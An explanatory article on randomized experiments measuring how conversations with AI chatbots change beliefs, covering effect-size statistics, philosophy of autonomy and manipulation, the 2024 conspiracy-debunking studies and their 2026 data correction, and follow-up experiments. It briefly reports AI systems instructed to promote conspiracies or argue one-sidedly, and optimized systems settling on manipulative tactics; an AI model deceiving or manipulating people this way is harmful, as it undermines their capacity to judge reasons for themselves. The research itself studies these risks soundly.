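# Randomized experiments on belief change after conversations with AI systems

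## How these experiments measure belief change, and what autonomy means here

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a computer program that has learned from a huge amount of text to write plausible replies to whatever a person types. Since 2024, researchers have randomly assigned tens of thousands of people to talk with these models and measured how the participants' beliefs changed. In some experiments, the AI argued against a conspiracy theory that the participant believed. In others, it argued for a conspiracy theory, a political candidate, a policy or a donation. Not all of the AIs were truthful, and participants did not always know what the AI was trying to do.

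Interpreting the results takes a little statistics, because researchers can report the same change in belief as 20%, 15 points or half a standard deviation. It also takes a little philosophy, because people can change their minds because they heard a good argument or because somebody deceived them, and readers can't tell which from the size of the change.

### From first rating to follow-up

Many of the experiments follow a design that Costello, Pennycook and Rand introduced in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, a set of experiments from early 2024 with Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants first describe, in their own words, a theory they find credible and then the evidence that led them to it. A language model condenses the answers into a single sentence. The participant then uses a slider to rate their confidence that the sentence is true,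 from 0 ("definitely false") through 50 ("uncertain") to 100 ("definitely true"). The sentence states the focal belief, the particular belief that the researchers hope to change. Using free-text answers means that no two participants rate quite the same statement, but it captures a belief each person actually holds and their reasons for it, both of which a fixed questionnaire might miss.

Not everybody counts in the analysis. Costello and colleagues kept only people who had described a genuine conspiracy theory and had rated it at 50 or above. (People who do not hold a belief cannot show anyone much about giving it up.)

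Next, the survey software randomly assigns each person to a treatment group or a control group. In the 2024 experiments, 60% went to the treatment group and 40% to the control group. For the treatment group, the model received the participant's theory, reasons and rating, plus an instruction to argue persuasively against the theory. The participant and the model then exchanged three rounds of messages, which took 8.4 minutes on average. People in the control group had a similarly structured conversation about the American medical system, their experiences with firefighters, or whether they preferred cats or dogs. Everybody knew they were talking with an AI. Afterwards, both groups rated the same sentence again on the same slider. In the first experiment, the researchers also asked people for the rating again 10 days and two months later.

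Later researchers have varied nearly every part of this procedure. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants named a theory they were unsure about and could send up to ten messages. If the AI had argued for the theory, they then had a corrective conversation and rated their belief a third time. Correcting people after trying to mislead them is the decent thing to do, but it means later ratings can't show how long the belief would have lasted without the correction.

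### Why chance has to pick the groups

People who seek out a chatbot to discuss a conspiracy theory probably differ from people who don't. They may already doubt the theory, for example. Comparing the two groups would not separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of those doubts. Random assignment deals with this problem, and with differences that nobody thought to measure, by making the groups alike on average before any conversation starts. If the groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the difference comes from how the researchers treated them.

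Comparing each person's ratings before and after the conversation can't isolate the AI's effect, because ratings also vary from one occasion to the next. Someone whose confidence hovers around 50 might answer 58 one time and 44 the next. A study that admits only people with ratings of 50 or more would include that person only when their first rating was high enough, so their second rating would tend to be lower even if nothing happened in between. This is called regression to the mean. Writing out one's evidence for a belief may also expose gaps in it, without any help from an AI.

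The control group goes through all of this as well, so its change shows roughly how far ratings would have drifted anyway. Researchers call it an active control when its members also talk with an AI, but about an unrelated topic such as cats and dogs. A group that only waited would also differ from the treatment group in not having had a conversation at all. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) used an active control and found that belief fell by 14.6 points in the treatment group and 1.4 points in the control group, so drift explained little of the fall. This comparison cannot show which part of the persuasive conversation changed people's beliefs. In addition, only people in the treatment group can guess what answer the researchers hope for, which could affect their ratings.

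### One result, several numbers

In a hypothetical experiment, average belief falls from 80 to 64 in the treatment group and from 80 to 79 in the control group. All the figures below describe this one result.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relative fall in the treatment group | 16 ÷ 80 | 20% |
| Treatment effect | 16 − 1 | 15 percentage points |
| Treatment effect in standard deviation units, if the spread is 15 | 15 ÷ 15 | 1.0 |
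| Treatment effect in standard deviation units, if the spread is 30 | 15 ÷ 30 | 0.5 |

The 20% figure is the most striking but the least useful for comparison. It leaves out the control group, whose ratings fell by one point without any persuasion. It also depends on the direction of the scale. If the same people were scored on disbelief, the treatment group would go from 20 to 36, a rise of 80%. The treatment effect, which is the average difference in outcome between people assigned to the two conversations, is 15 points whichever way the scale runs. These are percentage points, which measure the absolute difference between two scores on a 0–100 scale or between two shares. A candidate whose support rises from 40% to 44% has gained four percentage points, but the relative gain is 10%.

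In practice, researchers usually fit a regression instead of simply subtracting the averages. This is an equation that predicts each person's second rating from their first rating and their group, and the term for the group gives the treatment effect. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) uses this method for theories about two recent assassination attempts. Including the first rating corrects for chance differences in where the groups started and usually makes the estimate more precise. Researchers normally report the estimate with a 95% confidence interval, for example 15 points with an interval of 12 to 18. If they repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect.

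Studies measure belief on different scales, such as a seven-point questionnaire or a slider from 0 to 100. To make their results comparable, researchers divide each effect by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers scatter around the average. The result, written as *d*, therefore depends on the scatter as well as on the persuasion. In the invented example, the same 15-point effect gives a *d* of 1.0 when people answer much alike (a standard deviation of 15 points) and 0.5 when their answers differ more (a standard deviation of 30 points).

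The choice of standard deviation matters in the conspiracy experiments because admitting only people at 50 or above squeezes the first ratings into half the scale. In one group from the 2026 experiments by Costello and colleagues, belief fell by 10.9 points. The standard deviation was 15.6 before the conversation and 24.6 after it. Dividing by the earlier standard deviation gives a *d* of 0.70, and dividing by the later one gives 0.44. Costello and colleagues divided by the average of the two and reported 0.54. For comparisons between treatment and control, they used the standard deviation before the conversation, as did the researchers who studied the assassination attempts. None of these choices is wrong, but readers comparing values of *d* across papers should know which standard deviation each paper used.

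Some people assigned to the treatment never have the persuasive conversation, because they close the browser or, in studies of everyday chatbot use, never bring up the topic that would have prompted the persuasion. Suppose that the 64 in the invented example is the average among people who did talk with the AI, and that one in five of those assigned to the treatment did not, and ended at 79 like the controls. The average for everyone assigned to the treatment is then 67, which is 12 points below the controls. This difference is the intention-to-treat effect, the effect of being assigned to a condition, whether or not the person met the persuasive content. It measures what happens when people are offered the conversation, and it preserves the randomized groups. Leaving out people who quit can bias the comparison, since they may well be the ones the argument would not have persuaded.

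Dropout differed slightly between groups in the 2026 experiments. After starting the chat, 18 of 354 people in the standard treatment group left before the second rating, compared with 5 of 208 in the control group. Costello and colleagues reran the analysis counting everyone who left as having no change in belief, which comes close to an intention-to-treat estimate.

Follow-up ratings measure durability, the share of the immediate effect that remains later. If the invented treatment group is at 67 after two months and the control group is at 79, the effect has fallen from 15 points to 12, so its durability is 80%. Participants also drop out before follow-ups, as about a third did by the two-month mark in the first 2024 experiment, in nearly equal proportions from both groups.

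An average also doesn't show how many people changed their beliefs, or by how much. An average decrease of 15 points could mean that everybody became slightly less sure, or that a quarter of the group dropped by 60 points, from firm belief to firm disbelief, while the rest did not change. Some researchers therefore also report how many people crossed the midpoint of the scale.

### Autonomy, persuasion and manipulation

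All of these measures record how far a belief moved, but not how it moved, which is what matters for autonomy. For example, two people in the treatment group might both go from 80 to 64. One compared the AI's evidence with what she already knew and found that one of her own reasons was weak, while the other accepted an invented claim that every expert agrees. Their scores would be identical. It would therefore help to know whether anything else in each experiment, such as the accuracy of the AI's claims or what participants knew of its aim, can distinguish between such people.

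Epistemic autonomy here means a person's capacity to form and revise beliefs through their own assessment of reasons. Philosophers disagree about how much self-reliance this requires, and Matheson and Lougheed set out the rival answers in *Introduction: Puzzles Concerning Epistemic Autonomy*. Elizabeth Fricker describes an extreme version in which the autonomous person takes nobody's word for anything. She does not recommend it, because a human being who tried to live like that would have to be paranoid or irrational. Sandy Goldberg describes someone who judges by reasons she has, understands their significance and could explain how they bear on the question. Thomas Scanlon lets the autonomous person rely on other people's judgement, as long as she can give independent reasons for thinking it likely to be correct and weighs it against opposing evidence.

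The two conditions give different results whenever somebody learns from an expert. A patient who accepts a diagnosis because her doctor has an excellent record meets Scanlon's condition, but she probably fails Goldberg's because she could not explain how her scan supports the diagnosis.

Matheson, in *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy*, argues that it is a mistake to equate autonomy with independence. He describes a Maverick, who refuses all help and ends up with many false beliefs, and a Codependent, who defers to others even about whom to defer to. The autonomous thinker falls between them and manages her own inquiry, deciding what to look into, how to do it, and when to leave the matter to someone better placed. On this view she controls her inquiry much more than her beliefs, because nobody can believe something just by deciding to. Matheson compares a belief to the outcome of a job application,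 which the applicant does not bring about autonomously even though he applies autonomously.

Matheson also distinguishes autonomy as a character trait from autonomy as a right to inquire without interference. Respecting that right can conflict with helping people reach true beliefs. For example, judges keep prejudicial evidence from jurors because it is likely to mislead them, a practice philosophers call epistemic paternalism. Jurors may reach a more accurate verdict as a result, but the judge has chosen which evidence they can consider.

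Asking people whether they endorse their new belief may not settle whether the change was autonomous. Matheson illustrates why with a case from the philosopher Oshana. Harriet is content to be subservient to her husband because she believes she is his inferior, a belief her society has drummed into her. She has thoroughly made that belief her own, but Matheson still denies that she is autonomous, because of how she acquired it.

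Rational persuasion is the kind of influence that most philosophers regard as compatible with autonomy. In a broad sense, "persuasion" covers anything that changes a mind, but Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, reserve the word for giving people reasons that they can reflect on and evaluate. Their example is a manager at a car dealership who wants her sales staff to work late in summer. She might offer overtime pay, or point out that customers shop later on long days, so late hours would bring more commission. Either way, the staff decide. If she threatens to sack anyone who refuses, she leaves them no acceptable alternative, which is coercion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) applies the idea to AI and also requires persuaders to be open about what they want and to offer evidence that survives the other person's scrutiny. This standard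 is stricter than requiring good evidence alone, because someone can offer a sound reason while hiding why they are offering it.

Manipulation is harder to define. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding, but adds that researchers disagree about how to recognize it. Defining it as any influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion would be too broad, since that would include dressing up for a job interview. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) groups most of the serious proposals by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing a person's reasoning, tricking them, or pressuring them.

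Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation bypasses a person's conscious decision-making by staying hidden. They imagine someone who loves martinis but ought not to drink. Friends who parade martinis in front of him do not manipulate him, even if he gives in, because he can see what they are doing and weigh the temptation like any other consideration. If his friends instead secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol where he is sure to see them, and he decides to stay sober as a result, they have manipulated him, even though the articles may be entirely true and he himself thinks he made the better choice. If this is right, an influence can be manipulative even when the information is true and the result is good.

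The obvious difficulty with defining manipulation as hidden influence is that some manipulation is open. People subjected to nagging, guilt trips or peer pressure know what is happening, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts these among the cases a definition should cover. Susser and colleagues reply that a person who cannot resist such tactics has been coerced, while one who could have resisted has merely acted on bad reasons. This reply is consistent, but it excludes much of what people ordinarily complain about as manipulation.

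Accounts based on trickery define manipulation by the faulty state of mind that the manipulator produces, such as a false belief, excessive guilt or misdirected attention. Their defenders disagree about whose standard determines whether it is faulty. For Claudia Mills, manipulators must know that the reasons they give are bad. For Jason Hanna, the resulting state of mind must in fact be faulty. A person who sincerely passes on a falsehood is therefore not manipulating on Mills's account, but may be on Hanna's. Accounts based on pressure easily explain why nagging and emotional blackmail are manipulative, but do little to explain why a quiet lie is. Some philosophers therefore accept either trickery or pressure as sufficient. Others, including Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen, doubt that any list of necessary and sufficient conditions can define manipulation.

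Sarah Buss challenges the link between manipulation and autonomy. She points out that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that a fair amount of manipulation is benign, with courtship as her main example. Her critics can answer that false beliefs make it harder for people to achieve the ends they have chosen, which reduces their autonomy in some sense even when their ability to choose is unaffected.

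AI also raises the question of whether manipulation requires intent. Susser and colleagues think it does, and that someone must intend the influence to be hidden. But a program that tries out different messages and keeps whichever ones win the most votes for a candidate may settle on tactics that anyone would call manipulative in a human campaigner, though nobody chose them. One could drop the requirement of intent, deny that the program manipulates, or say that it does so only in a looser sense. Another proposal is that manipulators do not care whether their influence shows people any genuine reasons. That description might fit the program, or the designers who took no trouble to prevent the result. In a laboratory experiment, the researchers write the AI's instructions, so there is a record of what someone intended, but there may be no such record for habits that an assistant picked up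 in training.

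## Talking people out of conspiracy theories: the 2024 experiments and their 2026 correction

Before 2024, psychologists usually held that evidence does little to change a conspiracy theorist's mind. They thought people believe in secret plots because the belief meets a need, such as for certainty or control, and that showing them the evidence is bad doesn't remove that need. Past results gave little reason to doubt this. One meta-analysis of 273 estimates put the average effect of interventions against conspiracy beliefs at 0.16 standard deviations. However, much of that research had tried to make people resistant in advance, or had shown arguments to people whether or not they believed the theory, rather than trying to change believers' minds.

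Costello and colleagues suspected that the problem was the counterevidence. Committed believers often know a lot about their theory, including plenty that is wrong, and can out-argue a sceptic who has read less. Two people who think the CIA killed Kennedy may also have different reasons, and a standard rebuttal may address neither person's. A language model seemed to avoid both problems, because it can draw on a great deal of information and respond to whatever each person brings up.

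*Science* published their two experiments in September 2024. The authors have since corrected the data, and the results below are from before the correction.

### Two experiments with GPT-4 Turbo

The model was GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest at the time, without internet access. The researchers told it to "very effectively persuade" each person to stop believing, to work from the person's own reasoning and to use simple language. They did not tell it to be accurate or to give a fair account of the evidence on both sides. Its replies often ran to hundreds of words, with headings and lists, so participants had a fair amount to read in about eight minutes.

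Study 1 ran in January 2024. Of 1,055 Americans who completed the opening questions, 72% described a conspiracy theory they believed, somewhat more than earlier estimates would suggest. The researchers wondered whether a standard questionnaire, in which participants had just rated 15 famous theories, had prompted some of these answers. For Study 2, in February and March, they dropped the questionnaire and reworded the request for a theory. They also blocked pasting to stop participants from submitting answers copied from a chatbot. This time 65% of 2,286 people described a theory they believed.

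| As first published | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 774 | 1,553 |
| Treatment effect on the focal belief | 16.8 points | 12.3 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 13.8 to 19.7 | 10.1 to 14.7 |
| Effect in standard deviation units (*d*) | 1.15 | 0.79 |
| Relative fall in the treatment group | 21.4% | 19.4% |
| Relative fall in the control group | 1.0% | 2.9% |

The article's abstract reports a fall of about 20%, which is the relative fall in the treatment groups without subtracting the change in the control groups. The values of *d* are much larger than the 0.16 from earlier research, partly because the researchers divided by the spread of ratings before the conversation, which was only about 15 points.

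In Study 1, average belief in the treatment group fell from about 84 to roughly 66, so the typical participant became less sure but still leaned towards believing. After treatment, 27.4% of participants were below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of controls. *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024), a press release from the business school MIT Sloan, described this result as about one in four participants having "disavowed the conspiracy". That is too strong, because someone who moves from 55 to 45 crosses the midpoint without really disavowing the theory.

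The effect in Study 2 was about a quarter smaller. The researchers had changed several things between the two studies, so it is hard to tell why.

Participants rated a sentence that an AI had written for them, straight after writing out their reasons, and either the wording or the timing could have affected the first rating. In Study 1, however, 303 people had named a theory that closely resembled one in the opening questionnaire. They rated that questionnaire item before writing anything and again after the conversation. By this measure the effect was 12.0 points (*d* = 0.70), which is smaller than 16.8 but hard to explain by the AI's wording.

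A third sample, described as a replication, is much weaker evidence. Its participants came from Lucid, a survey marketplace whose respondents tend to be less attentive, and only 211 of the 901 who entered passed the attention checks. The analysis covered 101 people, whose belief fell by 11.0 points. All of them had the persuasive conversation, so there was no control group. Their belief ratings also started at an average of 88, which left much more room to drift down than up.

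### Ten days and two months later

The researchers asked the people in Study 1 to rate their belief again after 10 days and after two months. Average belief in the treatment group differed from its level at the end of the conversation by only 0.6 points at 10 days and 0.03 points at two months. The 95% interval for the two-month change extended about 2.3 points in either direction, so the data are consistent with losing a couple of points of the nearly 17-point effect, but not with losing half of it.

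That applies only to the people who came back, and at two months they were 529 of the original 774. Costello and colleagues still got an effect of 12.7 points when they made the pessimistic assumption that everyone who missed the follow-up had returned to their first rating. However, they put the missing group at 14%, which is close to the dropout at 10 days but less than half the dropout at two months. Making the same assumption about the 32% missing at two months would reduce the effect to roughly 11 points (16.8 × 0.68), which would still be large for one short conversation.

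The authors take the persistence as a sign that participants had seriously considered the arguments, because older research on persuasion links lasting change to careful thought and short-lived change to superficial cues. The persistence is reasonable evidence for that but far from conclusive, since people can also go on believing a confident falsehood for months if nobody corrects it.

### Which beliefs moved, and whose

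Costello and colleagues sorted the theories by subject and found no clear difference between subjects in how much the conversations reduced belief. Belief fell significantly for 11 of the 12 subjects common enough to analyse. The effect was 10.6 points for theories about fraud in the 2020 US presidential election and 11.8 for theories about COVID-19, both subjects linked to people's politics.

The person's attachment to the theory made more difference. The effect was smaller for participants who rated the theory as more important to their understanding of the world. Among those who gave the highest rating, it was 5.8 points (interval 0.3 to 11.4), so it was probably above zero but could have been tiny. People who endorsed almost all of the 15 famous theories still moved by 9.1 points on average.

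The conversations also worked better on people who trusted generative AI and on those who trusted institutions. This may limit how widely the method can be used, since many conspiracy theories are about institutions that the believer distrusts. For participants with minimal trust in AI, a statistical model fitted to the data still predicted effects of about 7 to 14 points.

All of these people had signed up to take surveys for money. The authors point out that believers who attend conspiracy events or belong to conspiracy groups might respond differently, and that perhaps few committed believers would choose to talk to such a chatbot.

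Belief in conspiracy theories that the conversations did not cover also fell. Across the famous theories in Study 1, excluding any that matched the person's own, average belief fell by 3.1 points in the treatment group and rose by 1.6 in the control group. Among theories the person had believed at the start, belief fell by 9.4 points after the persuasive conversation and 3.3 after the unrelated one, so about a third of the fall happened without any debunking. The groups still differed by 5.3 points after two months.

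This spillover could mean that people had become better at judging conspiracy theories, or only that they had become more doubtful about all of them. The questionnaire included three true conspiracies that help distinguish these explanations: the CIA's MK Ultra experiments, a rejected military plan called Operation Northwoods, and the tobacco industry's concealment of the harms of smoking. The researchers subtracted each person's average belief in the false theories from their average belief in the true ones. The treatment widened this gap by 1.5 points, with an interval from just below zero to 3.0. This is some evidence of better judgement, but it does not rule out general doubt.

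Study 2 replaced the questionnaire with questions about what people would do. After the persuasive conversation, participants were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory (by 0.39 standard deviations) and to ignore or argue with people who believed it (by 0.42). Their willingness to join a protest in support of the theory did not change detectably, but few had wanted to protest before the conversation.

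These are intentions, and the one attempt to measure an action failed. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write a petition against each person's theory and asked whether the person wanted to sign it. Many of the petitions did not oppose the theory. For someone who thought the government was hiding aliens, the model wrote a petition demanding more government transparency about aliens. When crowd workers rated 404 of the petitions, only about half were judged by a majority of raters to be against the theory, so the researchers left the signatures out of their analysis.

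### How accurate the AI was

A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims the model made in example conversations about each of the 11 main groups of theories. The fact-checker rated 127 true (99.2%), one misleading and none false, and found no liberal or conservative bias in any of them. The accuracy of the claims is important to whether the conversations respected people's judgement, because a participant who gives up a belief after hearing true and relevant evidence has at least had sound information to work with.

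But 128 claims is a small sample from some 2,000 participants' conversations, and the researchers chose the conversations as representative examples instead of drawing them at random. Even in a random sample, finding no false claims among 128 would be compatible with up to about 2.3% of all claims being false. Claims from the same conversation also tend to cover the same topic, so these 128 provide less information than 128 independent claims would.

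A fact-checker who takes claims one at a time also cannot easily see what the model left out. GPT-4 Turbo had instructions to argue one side, and it could have given a lopsided picture without saying anything false. The ratings do not show whether it mentioned the evidence that best supported the participant's view.

The omission may not have mattered much for most of these theories, because there was little good evidence to leave out, but it would matter more for a true one. About 1.2% of people in Study 2 named something that had really happened, such as MK Ultra or the Gulf of Tonkin incident, and the model had the same instructions to talk them out of it. Their belief rose by an estimated 6.5 points relative to controls, but the interval is so wide (−39 to 52) that the estimate is almost useless on its own.

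The effect was 16.3 points among the 30% of people with the most implausible theories. Among the 6% whose theories were one step less plausible than the established cases, it was 5.5 points and not distinguishable from zero. So the model seems to have been less persuasive where it had a weaker case. But GPT-4 Turbo also supplied the plausibility ratings, so the result partly shows that the model argued less effectively against claims it would itself have rated as plausible.

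The authors used the same model to classify the tactics in the conversations, and it labelled most of them as evidence and reasoning. They warn that nobody had validated those labels. In a later experiment, Costello and colleagues varied the conversation to find out which parts mattered. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) then showed in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that the method can also promote false beliefs.

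### The expression of concern and the corrected data

In February 2026, the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the journal's publisher, gave the paper its Newcomb Cleveland Prize. Carnegie Mellon University celebrated the award in *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*. Three months later, the authors told the journal about problems with their data. In June, the journal published an editorial expression of concern, a notice that warns readers about a paper while the editors investigate.

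According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the authors learned that some specific values in the 2024 article were hard to reproduce from the public dataset. They investigated and found that the screening rules in the article did not match those in the published analysis code, and that an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. The notice contains no allegation of misconduct.

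The accepted manuscript reports inconsistent sample sizes. Its abstract mentions 2,190 conspiracy believers, but the samples of 774 and 1,553 add up to 2,327. The researchers also describe excluding people who thought the AI had summarized their theory wrongly, about 9% of those in Study 2. The figure of 1,553 seems to include these people, because the reported numbers of men, women and others in that sample add up to only 1,407, which is what remains after removing them. It is not clear from Phelan's summary whether this inconsistency prompted the notice, but it could easily have confused someone trying to reproduce the results.

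On September 29, 2026, the authors posted corrected files in the study's public archive, which was first released with the article (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024, *Data from*). After screening, the corrected data include 748 people in Study 1 and 1,346 in Study 2. Of these 2,094 people, 2,044 have belief ratings from both before and after the conversation. The revised abstract still describes a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months.

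The correction also resolves a smaller mismatch between the manuscript and the code. The manuscript describes "robust" standard errors, which allow for some people's answers being more scattered than others', but the original code used a simpler kind, and the corrected analysis does too. This choice affects the width of the confidence intervals but not the estimated effects.

The archive's documentation gives the new sample sizes but does not restate the main effects. The authors put the corrected results and a detailed list of changes in a separate package on Zenodo, another public repository. All the effect sizes, intervals and percentages above for the 2024 experiments, including the 16.8 and 12.3 points, therefore predate the correction. *Science* does not appear to have published a formal correction by early December 2026.

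The authors report that the corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Costello said more firmly in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that none of the findings or conclusions would change. In June the journal was still evaluating the authors' assessment.

The number of participants reported in the abstract fell by 146, or about 7%. If the correction simply removed these people, and they had responded twice as strongly on average as everyone else, the original effect of 16.8 points would fall to about 15.8. The correction may also have added some people while removing others, but the errors would have to be much stranger than this to produce the whole effect.

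Evidence from other participants is more reassuring than any calculation. Costello and colleagues again found a large effect with new data in their 2026 experiment, though they were the same team. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who was not an author of the 2024 paper, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced its results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. The report of his comments includes no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is. Nyhan also thought that journals should rerun authors' code on their data before accepting a paper, which might well have caught these errors two years earlier.

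### Visitors to debunkbot.com

Expecting press coverage, the researchers had set up a public website, debunkbot.com, where anyone could describe a conspiracy theory and argue about it with the model. More than 30,000 people had visited by January 2025, when *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) examined the data from those who finished the conversation and agreed to share their answers. After the conversation, 61% were less certain of their theory, 17% were more certain and 23% had not changed (percentages total 101 because of rounding).

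Dollman calls this a replication in the subtitle, but unlike the original, it had no randomized control group. Everyone talked to the debunking model, so we can't know how many of the 61% would have given a lower rating the second time anyway. Similarly, some of the 17% may have become more convinced because a machine contradicted them, while others may just have placed the slider slightly differently.

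The visitors had also chosen to come. They were 48 years old on average and 89% white, and more of them had a doctorate than had only a high school diploma. Among those who gave their politics, 68% leaned Democratic and 11.5% Republican. About a third of respondents refused to let researchers use their data, and Dollman remarks that people suspicious enough to refuse are the ones researchers would most like to include in a study of conspiracy beliefs.

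Many visitors may not have meant what they wrote. The website invited them to test their beliefs against an AI and asked whether they would change their minds, which made it sound like a contest. Some claimed to believe that birds aren't real. The most common pair of ratings, given by 9% of people, was 100 both before and after the conversation. Another 6% answered 0 both times, so they had never believed the theory the model argued against. The 2024 experiments would have excluded people who started at 0, but Dollman reasonably kept everyone who started below 50, because a fall from 40 to 20 is also a real change in belief.

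Dollman's own conversations with the model may reveal more than the totals. In one, Dollman suggested that ketogenic diets might have benefits beyond cutting calories, and put the chance of this at 55%. The model argued as if the claim were absurd and Dollman were certain of it. Its instructions were to lower belief, regardless of the claim's merits or how unsure the person already was. Dollman instead proposed a "CalibrationBot" that would consider how plausible a claim was and help people reach a suitable level of confidence, even if that meant increasing it.

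## Which parts of a debunking conversation change minds

Unlike an ordinary correction, the 2024 conversations gave participants evidence aimed at their own reasons, several minutes of polite attention from a machine that many people regard as impartial, and a lot of text to read. Any of these might have changed their minds. The cause matters because someone who drops a theory because of the evidence has a better claim to have decided for herself than someone who was charmed or worn down.

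Costello and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in *Just the Facts* by changing one feature of the conversation at a time.

### Eight versions of the conversation

In the first of two experiments, 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the original conversation or to one of seven variations.

| Version | People | What the researchers changed |
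|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 333 | Nothing: the AI argues against the theory with reasons and evidence |
| Just the facts | 127 | The AI has instructions to inform rather than persuade |
| No facts | 129 | The AI has instructions to persuade without evidence, counterarguments or reasoning |
| Concise | 137 | The AI keeps its replies short, at about half the usual length |
| Overt | 132 | Participants learn beforehand that the AI will try to change their minds |
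| Adversarial | 131 | Participants learn that the exchange is a debate |
| Abstracted summary | 164 | The sentence that participants rate leaves out the evidence they gave |
| Belief first | 137 | Participants rate their belief before setting out their evidence, not after |

Only the no-facts version substantially weakened the effect. The AI in that version still told people their theory was false and could be friendly, tell stories or appeal to their feelings, but none of this made up for the missing arguments.

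The last two versions in the table tested whether the 2024 result came from how the researchers measured belief. The effect held up when the sentence participants rated left out details such as a particular photograph. If the sentence mentioned the photograph, a participant could lower their rating after admitting that the photograph was misleading, yet believe in the plot as firmly as ever. The effect also held up when people rated their belief before writing out their evidence, so the timing of the first rating does not explain it either.

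Length, framing and an apparently neutral AI could each still contribute to the effect, because the experiment was too small to detect modest contributions reliably. The researchers calculated that groups of about this size would give them an 80% chance of detecting a change that halved the effect. By the same arithmetic, they had only about a 30% chance of detecting a change that removed a quarter of it.

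Friendliness without arguments does poorly, and arguments do not need a friendly framing. But the experiment cannot show whether the same arguments would work if the AI delivered them with contempt, because no version made the AI rude. The adversarial version changed what participants expected, while the AI's instructions stayed the same. The concise version also does not show that a sentence or two would be enough, because half of a long reply can still contain plenty of evidence.

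In a 2025 version of the paper, Costello and colleagues made a bolder claim about the no-facts group, reporting a "null effect" where the November 2026 version reports a substantial reduction. The later wording is safer, particularly because the experiment had no comparison group that held an unrelated conversation, which would have shown how far ratings drift on their own.

The second experiment did include such a group. It also tested whether people need a conversation. Of 903 believers, 336 had the usual dialogue, now with GPT-5.2, and 364 read a single message that the AI had written in response to their theory and reasons. The single message also reduced belief, so people did not need to raise objections and hear them answered. Costello and colleagues suggest that human debunkers might do about as well if they had comparable evidence available. Few people would have that evidence, given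 the range of theories that participants bring up.

### A verdict without the evidence

If people simply defer to AI, hearing its verdict should be enough to change their minds. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested this with beliefs rooted in centuries of prejudice. In January 2025, they asked Americans about six antisemitic theories, such as the claim that families like the Rothschilds manipulate world events. Of the 2,432 people who passed an attention check, 1,224 rated at least one theory above the midpoint. Each of them described the theory they had rated highest and their evidence for it.

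Some participants then argued with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had instructions to make the strongest case it could and to focus on facts instead of scolding. Others talked with it about working from home. The rest had that same chat and then read that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that conspiracy theories are dangerous.

The debunking conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points compared with the chat about working from home (interval 10.5 to 15.7), and by 9.3 points compared with the warning (6.4 to 12.1). The warning, which gave only the verdict, therefore lowered belief by about 4 points. Rabb and colleagues also take the difference between the conversation and the warning as evidence that participants were not just giving the answer the researchers wanted, since people who read the warning could guess that answer too. This argument is reasonable,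 but participants may have felt more pressure to agree after several minutes of argument than after one message.

The participants' evidence also shows why a standard rebuttal might not address a particular person's reasons for believing a theory. For example, 112 people wrote about the Great Replacement, here the theory that Jewish groups are deliberately changing the makeup of the American population. Of the distinct claims they made to support it, 60% came from only one person each.

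Participants also rated how favourably they viewed Jews, on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, the debunking conversation made no clear difference (1.0 points, interval −0.6 to 2.5). But among the 266 people who started below 50, favourability rose by 7.3 points compared with the unrelated chat (3.5 to 11.2). Efforts to reduce prejudice usually encourage contact with the other group or ask people to take its perspective. This conversation concentrated on correcting false claims, yet it still seems to have reduced some people's hostility. However, it was somewhat less effective at changing the beliefs of the most hostile participants.

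About five weeks later, 896 people answered the questions again. Rabb and colleagues estimated that roughly half of the immediate change remained, both in belief and in the attitudes of people who had started out unfavourable. The evidence is stronger for belief, because the lasting change also appeared in a direct comparison of the assigned groups. That comparison showed no detectable lasting change in attitudes, perhaps because so few people had started below 50.

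A debunking conversation can also supplement the facts by appealing to what a person cares about. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two experiments before the 2024 presidential election, with 1,802 Republicans in total who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. The AI fact-checked each person's claim and tailored its arguments to either information or values. Both approaches reduced confidence in the claim more than a control conversation or a simple statement that the claim was wrong, and their effects did not differ significantly.

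Adding an appeal to values to fact-checking brought no detectable gain, and the experiments did not test an appeal to values alone. Belief fell most among the strongest election deniers, unlike in the antisemitism experiment, where the most committed believers did not show the largest falls. But the strongest deniers also had the most room to fall, so their larger drop may not mean they were more open to the arguments.

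### Theories only a few days old

If an AI changes minds by supplying evidence, it should struggle when there isn't much evidence yet. In July 2024, a gunman shot at Donald Trump during a campaign rally in Pennsylvania. Within days, people were claiming that the attack was staged or that Democrats had planned it, while almost nothing was publicly known about the gunman's motives. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports an experiment that surveyed 789 people between 3 and 11 days after the shooting and analysed the 472 who held a conspiratorial view of it. The researchers repeated the experiment in September 2025, about a week after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, with 1,042 people who held a conspiratorial view of that killing.

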